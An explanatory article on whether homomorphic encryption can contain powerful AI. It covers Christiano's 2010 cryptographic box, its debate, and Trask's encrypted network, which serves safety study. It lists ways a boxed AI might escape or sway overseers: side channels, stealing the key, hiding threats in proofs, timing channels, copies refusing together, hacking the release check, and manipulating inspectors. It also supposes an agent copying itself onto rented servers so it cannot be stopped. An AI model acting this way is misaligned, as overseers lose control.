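# Whether cryptographic access control can serve as a safety measure for powerful AI systems

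## Keys, encrypted computation and the four threats

Cryptographic access control for AI means that only the holder of a secret key can use a system's weights, read its outputs or authorise its actions. Banks have relied on this kind of cryptography for decades, and messaging apps now do too. Since 2010, a handful of researchers have asked whether it could make very capable AI systems safer, either by keeping them from people who would abuse them or by preventing them from acting on the world unsupervised. Their proposals range from encrypting an entire untrusted AI to requiring a signature for each step an AI agent takes.

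Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run the model and alter it. Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, has about eight billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 16 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Copying a model takes minutes, even if training it took months and a building full of processors.

Encryption turns readable data, such as that file, into a ciphertext, which looks like random digits to anyone without the secret key. The secret key is a number used to turn the ciphertext back into readable data. Many schemes add a second number, the public key, which the owner can share freely because it lets people encrypt data but not decrypt it.

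Ordinary encryption protects data on the way from one trusted place to another. As Hayes (2012) pointed out in *American Scientist*, it hides nothing from the recipient, who holds the key. This is a problem for AI because a model on an ordinary computer runs on unencrypted weights, so whoever controls the machine can read them while they are in use.

### What it means for encryption to be secure

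Cryptographers require encryption to hide partial information as well as the full message, since an attacker who learns half of a message, or only whether it says yes or no, may already have what he wants. Gentry (2010), in *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data*, presents the usual definition of security as a guessing game. The attacker chooses two messages, m0 and m1, receives a ciphertext of one of them, and has to say which one was encrypted. Blind guessing succeeds half the time, so if the attacker succeeds with probability 1/2 + ε, his advantage is ε. The scheme is secure when every efficient attacker's advantage is negligible.

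"Efficient" and "negligible" are defined in terms of a security parameter λ, which sets the length of the keys. An efficient attacker's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of λ. A negligible advantage shrinks faster than 1/λ^k for every constant k, so lengthening the keys soon makes the advantage too small to be useful.

Encryption that meets this standard has to be randomized. If a message always gave the same ciphertext, the attacker could encrypt m0 himself with the public key and compare the result with the ciphertext he was given. A developer who encrypts the same weights file twice therefore gets two ciphertexts with no visible relation except their length. An observer could see that length but could not tell either ciphertext from an encryption of a file of zeros of the same length.

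*Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) describes a working system in which a server generates text from a prompt it cannot read. According to the paper, no efficient observer can distinguish everything visible to the server during the run from encrypted zeros. The server still has access to the model's dimensions, the prompt's length and the number of words or word fragments to generate.

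All this holds only against attackers with limited time, since an attacker with unlimited time could try every key. Cryptographers prove that breaking the scheme would mean solving some mathematical problem, then assume that the problem has no efficient solution. Nobody has proved this assumption for any scheme discussed here. The evidence for it is that many able people have looked for a fast method and failed. These caveats matter more than usual with powerful AI, because the AI system itself is one of the possible observers.

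### Homomorphic encryption in small numbers

With a standard cipher, doing arithmetic on the ciphertext is useless. Schneier, in *Homomorphic Encryption Breakthrough*, gives the example of AES, the cipher used for most everyday encryption. If you double an AES ciphertext and decrypt the result, you get gibberish. Homomorphic encryption makes such arithmetic work, so someone without the key can compute on ciphertexts and obtain the encrypted answer. Rivest, Adleman and Dertouzos suggested in 1978 that a scheme might allow every possible computation, which is what "fully" homomorphic means. Gentry built the first one in 2009.

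A year later van Dijk, Gentry and colleagues (2010), in *Fully Homomorphic Encryption over the Integers*, published a version that uses nothing but whole numbers, and it is simple enough to work through by hand. The secret key is an odd number p. To encrypt a bit m, which is either 0 or 1, pick a large random number q and a small random number r and compute

c = p·q + 2r + m.

Decrypting c means dividing it by p and checking whether the remainder is even (the bit was 0) or odd (the bit was 1). Dividing removes the multiple of p, and 2r is always even, so the remainder has the same parity as m.

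Let p be 1001. With q = 57 and r = 3, an encryption of 1 is 57057 + 6 + 1 = 57064. With q = 40 and r = 2, another encryption of 1 is 40040 + 4 + 1 = 40045. One ciphertext is even and the other is odd, so the last digit doesn't reveal the encrypted bit. A worker who doesn't know p can add and multiply the ciphertexts.

| What the worker computes | Result | Remainder on division by 1001 | Decrypted bit | Correct bit |
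|---|---|---|---|---|
| (first ciphertext) | 57064 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| (second ciphertext) | 40045 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of the two | 97109 | 12 | 0 | 1 XOR 1 = 0 |
| Product of the two | 2,285,127,880 | 35 | 1 | 1 AND 1 = 1 |
| Square of the product | about 5.2 × 10¹⁸ | 224 | 0 | 1 AND 1 = 1 |

Adding two ciphertexts adds their remainders (7 + 5 = 12). Multiplying them multiplies the remainders (7 × 5 = 35), because every other term in the product contains a factor of p. On the hidden bits, addition acts as XOR (one or the other but not both) and multiplication acts as AND. XOR, AND and the constant 1 are enough to build any computation of a fixed length, from a keyword search to a neural network.

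The numbers here are far too small to be secure. Someone who holds the two ciphertexts could subtract a number from 1 to 10 from each, try all hundred combinations, and compute the greatest common divisor of each resulting pair with Euclid's algorithm. One of these pairs is 57057 and 40040, whose greatest common divisor is 1001. In a real scheme, the random part 2r + m is too large to guess this way. Finding p from numbers that are only near its multiples is then the approximate greatest common divisor problem, and the scheme's security depends on the assumption that this problem is hard.

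Safety of that kind requires large keys and very large ciphertexts. Gentry's example settings are λ bits for the random part, λ² bits for p and λ⁵ bits for q. Taken literally at λ = 100, they give a 10,000-bit key and a ciphertext of more than a gigabyte for each encrypted bit. Later schemes are much more compact.

The definition requires the output ciphertext to be no bigger, and no harder to decrypt, than a fresh one. Without this rule, a worker could attach the program to the encrypted data and send both back, leaving the key holder to decrypt the data and run the program. If the program were an untrusted AI, the key holder would be running it unencrypted on their own machine, which the encryption was meant to prevent.

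The worker also can't take shortcuts that depend on the data. As Gentry observes, skipping half of the data because it turned out not to matter would reveal something about it. So an encrypted computation has to process all its inputs, whatever they contain, and someone has to fix the size of its output in advance.

### Noise and bootstrapping

The last row of the table decrypts incorrectly. Squaring the product squares its remainder, giving 35 × 35 = 1225, but a remainder on division by 1001 must be less than 1001. The actual remainder is 1225 − 1001 = 224, which is even, so the decrypted bit is 0 instead of 1.

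Cryptographers call the remainder the noise of the ciphertext. Van Dijk and colleagues let r be negative as well as positive, so they take the remainder nearest to zero, and the noise has to stay below p/2 in size, which is about 500 in the toy example. Multiplication increases the noise much faster than addition does, because the number of binary digits in the noise of a product is roughly the sum of those in the noise of its two factors. In the toy example, the noise grows from 3 digits to 6 to 11, when only about 9 will fit. A neural network has many successive layers of multiplications, so a scheme that allowed only a few would be useless for it.

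Decrypting the bit and encrypting it again would clear the noise, but the worker has no key. Gentry's solution was to give the worker an encrypted copy of the key. Decryption is a calculation that takes a ciphertext and a key as inputs, so the worker can run it homomorphically with the encrypted key. The result is a new ciphertext of the same bit, whose only noise comes from the decryption calculation. This is called bootstrapping, and the worker must do it before the remainder wraps round, because the bit is then lost.

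Gentry describes a jeweller who locks gold in a glovebox so that her workers can shape it but not steal it. The gloves stiffen after a minute, so she supplies a second box with the key to the first locked inside, a third with the key to the second, and so on. Whenever the gloves stiffen, the worker puts the old box inside the next one, unlocks it using the new gloves and continues shaping the gold. This works only if unlocking a box takes less than a minute, with some time left to work on the gold.

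In mathematical terms, that condition means the scheme must be able to run its own decryption and at least one further operation before the noise gets too large. The whole-number scheme narrowly fails this test because dividing by p takes too many multiplications. Gentry solves this by publishing a hint, a long list of numbers that includes a few, known only to the key holder, that add up to almost exactly 1/p. A short addition then replaces the division. This requires a second hardness assumption, that nobody else can efficiently pick those few numbers out of the list. The key holder can avoid preparing a long chain of keys by encrypting the secret key under its own public key, but this requires a third assumption, that doing so is safe. Gentry knew of no attack on this for his scheme, but he noted that its safety is typically difficult to prove. Kanpak and Unat still rely on this assumption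 in 2026, and they report that every deployment that bootstraps does too.

Current systems for language models mostly use the CKKS scheme, which packs thousands of ordinary decimal numbers into one ciphertext. In CKKS, the limit is the number of levels a ciphertext has. Each successive multiplication uses up one level, and a bootstrap restores them. With Kanpak and Unat's settings, a ciphertext has 13 levels to use between bootstraps, and one bootstrap takes 368.4 milliseconds on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre processor. That is about a thousand times as long as a multiplication, so nearly all engineering work on encrypted AI aims to bootstrap less often.

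### Who holds the key

Encrypted computation is usually meant to protect the customer's privacy. *Private AI* (Lauter, 2021) describes it as letting a cloud service operate on private data without decrypting it. *CryptoNets* (Gilad-Bachrach et al., 2016) gave an early demonstration, in which a neural network running on one PC read encrypted images of handwritten digits with 99% accuracy, at around 59,000 predictions an hour, without decrypting the images or the answers.

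In this arrangement, the user holds the secret key and the provider's model is unencrypted. Kanpak and Unat's server keeps the weights in readable form. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) do the same in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, and state that protecting the weights is not one of their aims. A practical reason for leaving the weights readable is that multiplying a ciphertext by an unencrypted number takes less computation than multiplying two ciphertexts.

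As a safety measure, the usual arrangement is nearly useless and may do harm. A thief who breaks into the provider's server finds the weights ready to use. The provider can also no longer see what its customers ask for, so it loses the chance to notice someone planning a crime.

The safety arrangement gives the secret key to a different party, a human operator. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) describes it as a way of "boxing" an artificial general intelligence, an AI system at or above human level across a wide variety of tasks. The AI is encrypted, so its predictions and actions also come out as ciphertexts, which the operator decrypts only when he wants to. The review cites a programming tutorial by the machine-learning researcher Andrew Trask, *Building Safe A.I.* (2017), which claims two benefits. The first is that thieves gain nothing from an encrypted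 network, so its owner can train it on machines he does not trust. The second is that an encrypted prediction presumably has no effect on the outside world, because nobody there can understand it without the key.

Both arrangements use the same mathematics, so news about one is easily mistaken for news about the other. When engineers report that an encrypted language model has become several times faster, they nearly always mean a system that encrypts the prompt but leaves the model readable. This gives the weights no added protection. The safety arrangement requires that the people running the machine be unable to read the model and that someone elsewhere hold the key.

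Anyone with the public key can still send questions and data to an encrypted AI, but only the holder of the secret key can read its output. In the whole-number scheme, the public key is a list of encryptions of zero, and a person encrypts a bit by adding it to a random selection from that list.

Three other tools have similar aims but rest on different assumptions. Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute something together without learning each other's inputs, as long as not too many of them collude. A hardware enclave is a protected part of a processor, designed so that the machine's operator cannot read its memory. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that its users have to trust the chip's manufacturer and, in practice, whoever guards the building. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that anyone can still run it but nobody can read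 its inner workings or usefully change them.

### Four threats

How much protection cryptographic access control provides depends on whether the source of the danger holds the keys. In this section, the controlling party is the developer, state or person who holds the keys and decides what the model is used for. Everyone else is an outside party.

The original purpose of access control is to prevent theft by outsiders. An intruder who copies the weights file from a data centre can run the model on their own machines and train it to stop refusing requests. The developer cannot monitor the intruder or switch off the copy.

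An outside user can do damage without having the weights. For example, a customer with an ordinary subscription might ask the model to help him write ransomware that locks a hospital's records. He doesn't need a secret key to the model as long as the company sends him an answer he can read, so encrypting the weights would not stop him. Restricting what the model will do for people with only ordinary access might stop him.

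Another threat is misuse by whoever controls the model. The head of the company that built it, or a government that has taken over the company, could order it to search a country's private messages and list political opponents. This requires no break-in, because the person giving the order holds the key, and stronger encryption only makes that person's control more exclusive. Only dividing the key or giving someone else a veto can help against this threat.

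The last threat is autonomous action by the model. Suppose a company gives an AI agent access to its cloud account and a long calculation to finish. The agent rents more servers and copies itself onto them so that nobody can interrupt the job, though no human asked it to. Everitt and colleagues list self-preservation and acquiring resources among the intermediate goals that would help an agent achieve almost any final goal, which is why many researchers expect such behaviour even without malice. The weights may end up on a stranger's server, as they would after a theft. But the agent was already running with the access its work required, so protections against outside thieves would not have stopped it.

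### Keeping secrets and limiting effects

Encryption keeps information secret, but much of what people want from a safety measure is a limit on what a system can do to the world. It is easy to mistake secrecy for such a limit. If an e-mail telling a broker to sell shares is encrypted, nobody can read it on the way, but the broker still sells the shares. A digital signature, which is a number that only the key holder can produce and anyone can check, can limit actions. When a bank transfer requires one, the bank pays out only if the signature is valid, whether or not the amount is secret.

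Computer security has long distinguished confidentiality from integrity. As Allen and colleagues use the terms, confidentiality means that the wrong people cannot read the data, and integrity means that nobody has tampered with the data or the computation. They also show how a lack of integrity can cause confidentiality to fail. For example, someone sends a medical question over a perfectly private channel to what he believes is a trustworthy AI service, but the program at the other end has instructions to forward everything to an insurance company.

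Homomorphic encryption alone provides confidentiality but not integrity. In the toy scheme, adding 1 to the ciphertext 57064 changes the remainder from 7 to 8, which flips the decrypted bit from 1 to 0. An attacker can do this without knowing the key or the bit. A hostile operator could likewise damage an encrypted model without being able to read it, or run a different program in its place. Fan and colleagues, and Kanpak and Unat, rule this out by assuming that the server may try to learn the data but carries out the agreed computation faithfully. That assumption is reasonable for a cloud company with a reputation to lose, but a safety case for an untrusted AI on untrusted machines would have to argue for it or add some proof that the right computation took place.

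The safety arrangement tries to use secrecy to limit the AI system's effects. It assumes that nobody can act on an output they can't read, which is largely right as long as the output remains encrypted. Information might still leak through a side channel, meaning an unintended trace in timing, power use or radiation. Kanpak and Unat's server closes off the most obvious side channel by performing the same sequence of operations whatever the encrypted values are.

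But an AI is useful only if the key holder eventually decrypts some of its outputs, such as a drug design or a piece of software. After that, encryption can't control what a text persuades him to do or what the software does when he runs it. Safety then depends on the release check, the test an output must pass before decryption. The person who shared Trask's tutorial on the forum LessWrong was careful not to overclaim, introducing it as possibly useful but not as an attempt to solve the control problem, which is how to keep a system more capable than its makers under their control.

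## Christiano's 2010 proposal to run an untrusted AI under encryption

A year after Gentry built the first fully homomorphic encryption scheme, Paul Christiano suggested using one to confine an AI. Christiano, then a cryptographer and later a well-known AI safety researcher, posted the proposal, *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, on LessWrong on 18 December 2010. On that forum, "unfriendly" described any AI whose goals were not good for humanity, including one that was merely indifferent to people, while "friendly" described an AI whose goals were good for humanity.

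Christiano imagined that someone brings you the design for Hal, an AI that can improve itself. Nobody can prove that Hal is safe, but it could probably turn itself into an AI that somebody could prove safe. Christiano doubted that it would be enough to run Hal on a computer with no network connection or screen and let a program check the result. Any computer gives off heat and radio waves, and it is hard to say what a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could do with them. He wanted a way to contain Hal that would work even if nobody had thought of every way it could escape.

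### The scheme step by step

1. The operator creates a public key and a secret key, and keeps the secret key away from the computer that will run Hal.
2. He encrypts Hal's code with the public key, together with the data about the world that Hal needs.
3. The computer runs the encrypted Hal for a fixed time, using only the public key. Hal's output is a ciphertext.
4. The operator destroys Hal and keeps only that output.
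5. The computer runs the release check on the output, still under encryption. The result is a single encrypted bit: 1 if the output is the code of a provably safe AI, and 0 if it isn't.
6. The operator decrypts this bit. If it is 0, he stops there.
7. If it is 1, the computer runs the new AI under encryption, and the operator decrypts the one message it produces.

One commenter objected that homomorphic encryption can hide data but not programs, and cited a proof that no general method can hide a program's workings from the person running it. Christiano replied that a program is just data to an interpreter, the software that carries out a program's instructions. The computer runs a publicly known interpreter with the encrypted Hal as its input. That proof is about obfuscation, where the person running the hidden program sees its real output, but in Christiano's proposal that person sees only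 ciphertext.

*A Solution to Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (Terrisse, 2026) illustrates this with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. A starting pattern can represent any program. If the operator encrypts the pattern, the person running the computer knows only the size of the grid and the number of steps. As far as he can tell, he is applying the rules to a random grid.

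### Why an encrypted run should have no effect

Christiano argues that Hal's run is harmless because anyone who could detect an effect of it could also break the encryption, which is believed to be impossible. This kind of proof is called a reduction.

Suppose someone has a detector, meaning any efficient procedure that examines the world during and after the run and either goes off or doesn't. It could be a radio receiver next to the computer or a count of the people still alive a week later. The detector goes off with probability p when the computer runs Hal, and with probability q when the computer runs a harmless program of the same length, such as one that adds up random numbers.

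The detector's owner can now play the guessing game that defines secure encryption, with Hal's code as m0 and the harmless program as m1. He runs the ciphertext he receives, which requires only the public key, and watches the detector. If it goes off, he guesses Hal, and otherwise he guesses the harmless program. He is right with probability

½·p + ½·(1 − q) = ½ + (p − q)/2.

Suppose the detector goes off in 30% of Hal's runs (p) and 10% of the harmless ones (q). An attacker who guesses "Hal" whenever it goes off, and "harmless" otherwise, wins 60% of the time, an advantage of 0.1. A secure scheme makes any such advantage negligible, so p and q must be almost equal. Whatever Hal does inside the box, the effect on the outside world is therefore almost the same as if the computer had been adding random numbers.

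The processor's heat and radio waves depend on the ciphertexts passing through it, and no efficient observer can tell Hal's ciphertexts from those of the harmless program. This argument therefore doesn't require a list of the physical tricks Hal might try.

LessWrong users tried to find ways around it. One suggested that Hal could encrypt random things with the public key until a ciphertext happened to contain a readable message. Christiano answered that the encryption uses random numbers that Hal never sees, so Hal can't predict what its own ciphertexts look like. Another thought that Hal might signal through which parts of its program it ran and which it skipped. But an encrypted program can't skip anything, because it computes both sides of every if-statement and selects the right result afterwards (Kun, 2024, *FHE Overview*).

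The reduction covers the effects of the run, but not the effects of people knowing about it. A real operator knows which program he is running, unlike the player in the guessing game. One commenter worried that an operator could foresee Hal creating humanlike minds inside the box and torturing them until he released it. He might then give in to this threat without ever receiving it. Christiano replied that this danger exists as soon as Hal's code does, whether or not anyone runs it. Another user conceded most of this but thought a running Hal would worry people more than a file on a disk, which seems right.

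The argument also depends on a hardness assumption. Terrisse points out that proving such an assumption would settle whether P equals NP, which is still an open question. Terrisse's own design needs no such assumption because it splits the computation among several parties.

### Keeping the key away from the AI

The proof also requires Hal to be, in Christiano's words, "sufficiently isolated from the private key". The operator uses this key when he creates it and when he decrypts the results, and Hal no longer exists by the first decryption. During the run, the computer has at most the encrypted copy of the key needed for bootstrapping.

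Hal might still learn the key from the data it receives. Christiano notes that calculations with a secret key usually leak a little information as radiation, and a sufficiently powerful AI might recover the key from exhaustive sensor data. For example, a recording made in the building on the day the operator created the key could reveal the key to Hal. For anyone "exceptionally paranoid", Christiano suggests doing these calculations on a quantum computer, or even shredding the key and inventing a new cryptographic tool to reveal the final message.

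*Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* (Terrisse, 2023) gives a historical example of such a leak. In the Second World War, the US Army and Navy used a Bell Telephone machine called the 131-B2, which encrypted messages with a one-time pad, a cipher that is secure even against an attacker with unlimited time. In 1943 a Bell researcher noticed that a distant oscilloscope in the lab spiked whenever the machine combined a message with its key, and that the message could be read from the spikes. Attempts to disguise the spikes failed, and the Signal Corps eventually asked its staff to control the area within 30 metres of the machine.

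As Terrisse points out, this leak happened during encryption, when the machine was handling the readable message. A computer that works only on ciphertexts never handles readable text. In Christiano's scheme the vulnerable moments are few and the operator can choose when they happen, for example by decrypting the pass-or-fail bit in a shielded room a week after destroying Hal. This makes side channels a smaller problem for the box than for a bank's payment terminal, which uses its keys all day in a shop. Terrisse is more pessimistic and guesses, without data, that a superintelligence would have about a 95% chance of finding a flaw even in a box that thousands of cryptographers had declared perfect.

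The choice of encryption scheme also affects security. CKKS, the usual scheme for language models, gives approximate answers, and the small error in a decrypted answer depends on the secret key. In 2020, cryptographers showed that someone who sees these answers alongside their ciphertexts can sometimes work out the key. The attack worked on four widely used software libraries under several settings, and their developers added defences before the result became public. Releasing one bit reveals far less than releasing the raw decrypted numbers.

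### A check that a machine can apply

In the LessWrong discussion, Christiano said that the weak point of his scheme was the test for friendliness, not the quarantine. A human can't perform the test without being exposed to whatever Hal has written. A program has to do it, so someone must first define a safe AI precisely enough for a computer to recognise one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong and an early writer on the dangers of superintelligence, thought this ruined the plan. The box is useful only if people can build a hostile superintelligence and verify a mind it designed, but can't yet build a safe AI themselves. He considered this combination very unlikely. The proof techniques he had in mind were for an AI that starts out fairly simple, is built by well-meaning people, and has to keep its goals through a billion rewrites of its own code. Verifying a finished mind from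 a hostile designer would take considerably stronger techniques.

Christiano disagreed, adding a note to his post that certifying friendliness was probably very hard but likely to be significantly easier than finding a friendly AI. One reason, raised in the discussion, is that Hal could be required to write a proof that its new AI is safe, so the release check would only have to verify the proof. A computer can check a formal proof in time roughly proportional to its length, whereas a blind search for a proof n bits long might have to try 2^n candidates.

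This answers the worry about stronger proof techniques well, since Hal would do the difficult part, but it doesn't help with stating what Hal has to prove. One commenter described the problem as choosing the axioms rather than proving the theorems. Nobody could write "this AI is good for humanity" as a mathematical statement in 2010, and nobody can now.

Christiano suggested a less demanding check. If researchers had one AI they knew to be friendly and a list of changes that provably keep an AI friendly, the check could accept any program that comes with a sequence of those changes leading to it from the original AI. But this requires a friendly AI to start from, which is most of what Yudkowsky said people would need to build one themselves, so Hal would only speed up a project that had already solved its hardest problem.

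The check must also never pass an unsafe AI. Rejecting safe ones does little harm, but even a tiny error that lets an unsafe one through is fatal, because Hal will search for exactly the cases that exploit it. A spam filter that misses one message in a million is excellent because spammers don't know which message it will miss, but a superintelligence might work that out. A theoretical result from 2025 also puts general limits on what output filters can guarantee.

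Hal's output could also attack the program that runs the check, as a malicious file can take over the program that opens it. Christiano advised against ever using a check too complicated to prove correct. Another user proposed running several checks that shared no code. If Hal has an independent 50% chance of fooling each of two checks, it has a 25% chance of fooling both. A third user doubted that anyone could know the chances were independent against such an opponent, and nobody gave a convincing answer.

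### Counting the AI's choices

Christiano's note also described a more modest use for the box, asking the AI to solve problems whose answers a computer can check. Two days later he developed this idea in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, which compares the AI to a hostile genie in a bottle who can speak only through a filter.

If the AI can send any message of n bits, it has 2^n messages to choose from. A release check reduces this number. If K messages would pass the check, the AI has K + 1 options, including sending nothing, so it controls log₂(K + 1) bits of the output.

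Suppose you ask for the two prime factors of 8051, smaller one first. The only message that passes is "83, 97", so K is 1. The AI can answer or refuse, but it can't add a threat or a bribe, because then the message would fail. If you ask for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers, K is enormous because the same proof can be written in countless ways. Christiano warns that a valid proof could contain a coded threat. Similarly, a program that correctly predicts the motion of galaxies could be a destructive AI.

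The AI could also send information through the timing of its reply. If it could choose the millisecond of its reply within a ten-minute window, it would have 600,000 options, or about 19 bits, even if the reply itself were always the same. Christiano's filter therefore accepts messages during the first ten minutes and always reports at exactly ten minutes.

| What the operator receives | The AI's options | Bits it controls |
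|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail, at a fixed time | 2 | 1 |
| The only correct answer or nothing, at a fixed time | 2 | 1 |
| The only correct answer, at a millisecond the AI chooses within ten minutes | 600,000 | about 19 |
| Any text of 32 characters, at 8 bits each | 2^256 | 256 |
| Any text of 8,192 characters, at 8 bits each | 2^65,536 | 65,536 |

Nobody knows how many bits an untrusted AI could safely output. When a reader asked Terrisse about 65,536 bits, he answered that 8,192 characters seemed more than enough to persuade someone to open the box, and that he expected even 256 bits to be too many if people studied them closely. The only experiments used human players. According to LessWrong's *AI Boxing (Containment)* page, Yudkowsky played a boxed AI in five text chats and Justin Corwin did so in 26, and they often persuaded the person guarding the box to release them. These games are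 weak evidence about how easily a professional guard would give in, because Yudkowsky never published his transcripts and his opponents had volunteered. Still, the players won many of the games with only human abilities.

Answers like "83, 97" are safe but rarely what people would want from a superintelligence. Christiano thought he could extend the method to problems with many solutions by asking a long series of yes-or-no questions, each to a fresh copy of the AI. The first question is whether it can find a proof one symbol long, the next whether it can find one two symbols long, and so on until a copy succeeds. Further questions then determine the proof bit by bit, such as whether a proof of that length starts with 0 and, if so, whether one starts with 00. The filter checks each proof and releases only a yes or a no. The operator rewards every copy that finds a proof and destroys the others.

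The result would be the shortest proof, or the alphabetically first if several were equally short. None of the copies would seem to have influenced which proof that was. Christiano estimated that a more efficient series of about 80 questions would be enough for a proof of length one trillion.

Other users pointed out that a copy can refuse even when it knows a proof. If the copies expect each other to reason the same way, they could all refuse until the questions led to a proof that suited them, such as one with a harmful message hidden inside. Each copy controls only one bit, but 80 copies acting together could control up to 80 bits. Christiano added a note to his post saying that the scheme "doesn't work at all".

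Refusing to answer can help the AI even when there is only one question, because an operator who gets a "no" may decide that the AI needed more computing power and try again with a larger machine. A correct answer could also be dangerous in itself, even if the AI had no freedom to choose it. Christiano's example is that almost all cures for cancer might also wipe out humanity.

### Who can still open the box

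The scheme is meant to prevent the model from acting autonomously, and during the run it is as secure as the encryption and the isolation of the key. It also gives some protection against theft, since a thief who copies the encrypted Hal can't use it. Someone could still steal the design beforehand, when the operator has it in readable form. Misuse by outside users isn't a risk, because only the operator uses Hal, and only to receive one message.

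The scheme gives no protection against the person who holds the secret key, who can skip the check and decrypt whatever he likes. A commenter pointed out that he might do this out of curiosity about an answer that had failed the check. Christiano agreed that this was a problem and hoped to replace the secret key with a restricted one that could decrypt only legitimate outputs, which he thought was probably impossible with ordinary computers but possible with quantum ones. Jaworski (2024), in *FHE Can't Save Us*, sees a danger even if everyone follows the rules, because whoever holds the keys and runs the check would decide whether and when a superintelligence enters the world. Jaworski considers that much power in one place a risk comparable to the AI itself.

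### Encryption prevents inspection

Developers normally judge an AI system's safety by reading its output, and interpretability researchers study the calculations inside it, for example to look for signs of deception. Neither method works on an encrypted model. Christiano told a commenter that an onlooker couldn't even tell whether the AI had given up and was doing nothing.

The operator gets only one bit, so failure is hard to learn from. If the check returns 0, the operator cannot tell whether Hal refused to cooperate, was unable to solve the problem, or designed a safe AI that the check was too strict to accept.

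He could decrypt and inspect Hal's internal calculations, but this would let out far more than one bit. A one-megabyte picture of a model's activity contains eight million bits. The picture depends on the model's calculations, so a model that knew about the picture and could influence those calculations could also influence the people looking at it. LessWrong users debated this in 2022, after one argued that interpretability tools give an AI a way to attack its developers.

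One idea in that debate was for developers to encrypt the entire training process, including the programs that inspect and correct the model, and release only a small result at the end. The AI couldn't hack the computer that was training it. But it might still take over everything inside the encryption, including the inspection programs, and then show its developers whatever would persuade them to loosen the restrictions slightly. An encrypted inspection that reports pass or fail is another release check, and the AI has the same reasons to try to fool it.

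The operator can at least study Hal's code before encrypting it, but Hal rewrites itself, so after an hour the encrypted program may have little in common with the one he read.

Encryption keeps people from inspecting an AI's internals. If the AI can't yet manipulate the people who would study it, inspection is probably worth more than encryption. If it can, encryption makes more sense, but the operator then depends entirely on a formal check that nobody knows how to write.

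### Christiano's later doubts

In his second post of 2010, Christiano wrote that he did not think boxing an AI was a good idea. He still thought it worth studying, because people might have little control over when a dangerous AI became possible, and because they could learn how to design safer systems by working carefully on containment.

Christiano was more sceptical in a later comment, written when someone proposed a prize for research on this kind of encryption. He said the post was quite old, from before he had really got into AI safety, and that he had mostly liked the amusing idea of encryption protecting people from data, instead of the other way round.

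Christiano no longer thought that side-channel attacks by an incredibly sophisticated AI were likely to be an important part of the problem. He expected companies to deploy AI systems widely, or use them internally, in ways that let the systems cause plenty of trouble well before an AI used as sparingly as Hal could transform anything. The objection leaves the reduction intact, but it means that the box would probably not contain the systems causing the trouble. Jaworski adds a commercial reason to expect this. Investors fund AI development because they want the systems deployed, and the box exists to prevent deployment.

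Christiano's other objection was the slowdown. In 2010 he guessed that an encrypted program would run a couple of billion times slower than normal on dedicated hardware, and said he wouldn't be surprised if smart people eventually got this down to a factor of 100. In the later comment he thought even a factor of 10 was probably too much. He expected developers to get more from ordinary protection against side channels, with a tiny fraction of the overhead, and from being careful about how they use an AI's outputs and how far they let it pursue plans they can't understand.

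## Trask's encrypted network and the cost of encrypting today's models

Christiano's box was a thought experiment, but on 17 March 2017 Andrew Trask (iamtrask, 2017) published a tutorial with code that implements a small part of the idea. The code trains a neural network whose weights stay encrypted throughout, while the training data remains readable. Earlier work such as CryptoNets had encrypted the data and left the weights readable.

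Trask hoped for AI that could learn enough to cure cancer, while a human holding the key controlled what anyone did with that knowledge. He called his code "toy-ish". The obstacles he met in a tiny network are much larger in a modern language model, and they account for most of the overhead of encrypting one.

### How the demonstration worked

A neural network learns by making a prediction, receiving an error signal and adjusting its weights. Nearly all of this is addition and multiplication, which a homomorphic scheme provides. The exception in Trask's network was the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−x), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. He replaced it with the first four terms of its Taylor series:

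1/2 + x/4 − x³/48 + x⁵/480.

The substitute for the sigmoid works only when its inputs are small. At x = 1 it gives 0.7313, close to the true value of 0.7311. At x = 4 it gives 2.3, although a sigmoid can never exceed 1.

Trask considered two stronger encryption schemes, YASHE and FV, but chose one that was easier to explain and, as he warned, possibly less secure. It came from Zhou and Wornell, in *Efficient Homomorphic Encryption on Integer Vectors and Its Applications*, who gave up some generality for speed. The scheme encrypts a list of whole numbers x. The secret key is a matrix S, and the ciphertext c satisfies

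S·c = w·x + e,

where w is a fixed large number and e is a little noise. The key holder multiplies c by S, divides by w and rounds. If w is 16, the hidden number is 5 and the noise is 3, then S·c is 83. Dividing by 16 gives 5.19, which rounds to 5. The public key is another matrix, M, which turns a readable list into a ciphertext.

Because the scheme handles only whole numbers, Trask multiplied every decimal by 1,000. To compute 0.2 × 0.5, the program multiplies 200 by 500, gets 100,000, and divides by 1,000 twice.

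He first trained a network on XOR and then on film reviews from the website IMDB, which it had to label as positive or negative:

1. The owner encrypts the starting weights with the public key.
2. For each review, the computer averages the encrypted weights of the words that occur in it and calculates an encrypted prediction.
3. It compares the prediction with the correct label, which gives an encrypted error.
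4. It uses this error to adjust the encrypted weights, then moves on to the next review.

The program processed about two reviews a second. After 1,042 reviews, or 4.33% of the training set, it had labelled 75.6% of them correctly. At that speed, a single pass through the whole set would have taken more than three hours.

Trask's program decrypted each prediction as it ran so that it could display the accuracy. An owner training the network on someone else's computer couldn't do this without putting the secret key on that computer. To find out whether the network was learning, the owner would have to fetch the encrypted results and decrypt them elsewhere.

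A month later, Dahl (2017) repeated the exercise in *Private Deep Learning with MPC* using secure multi-party computation, assuming three parties who don't collude. Trask went on to work on OpenMined, an open-source project for private AI. An O'Reilly conference programme describes his later demonstration of a network trained with both the data and the model encrypted.

### Whether a thief could read the network

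Cryptographers had already broken the encryption scheme Trask used, which undermines his first claim, that thieves would gain nothing from the encrypted network. Bogos, Gaspoz and Vaudenay (2016) published three attacks on the scheme in *Cryptanalysis of a Homomorphic Encryption Scheme* the year before his tutorial, and a peer-reviewed version followed in 2018.

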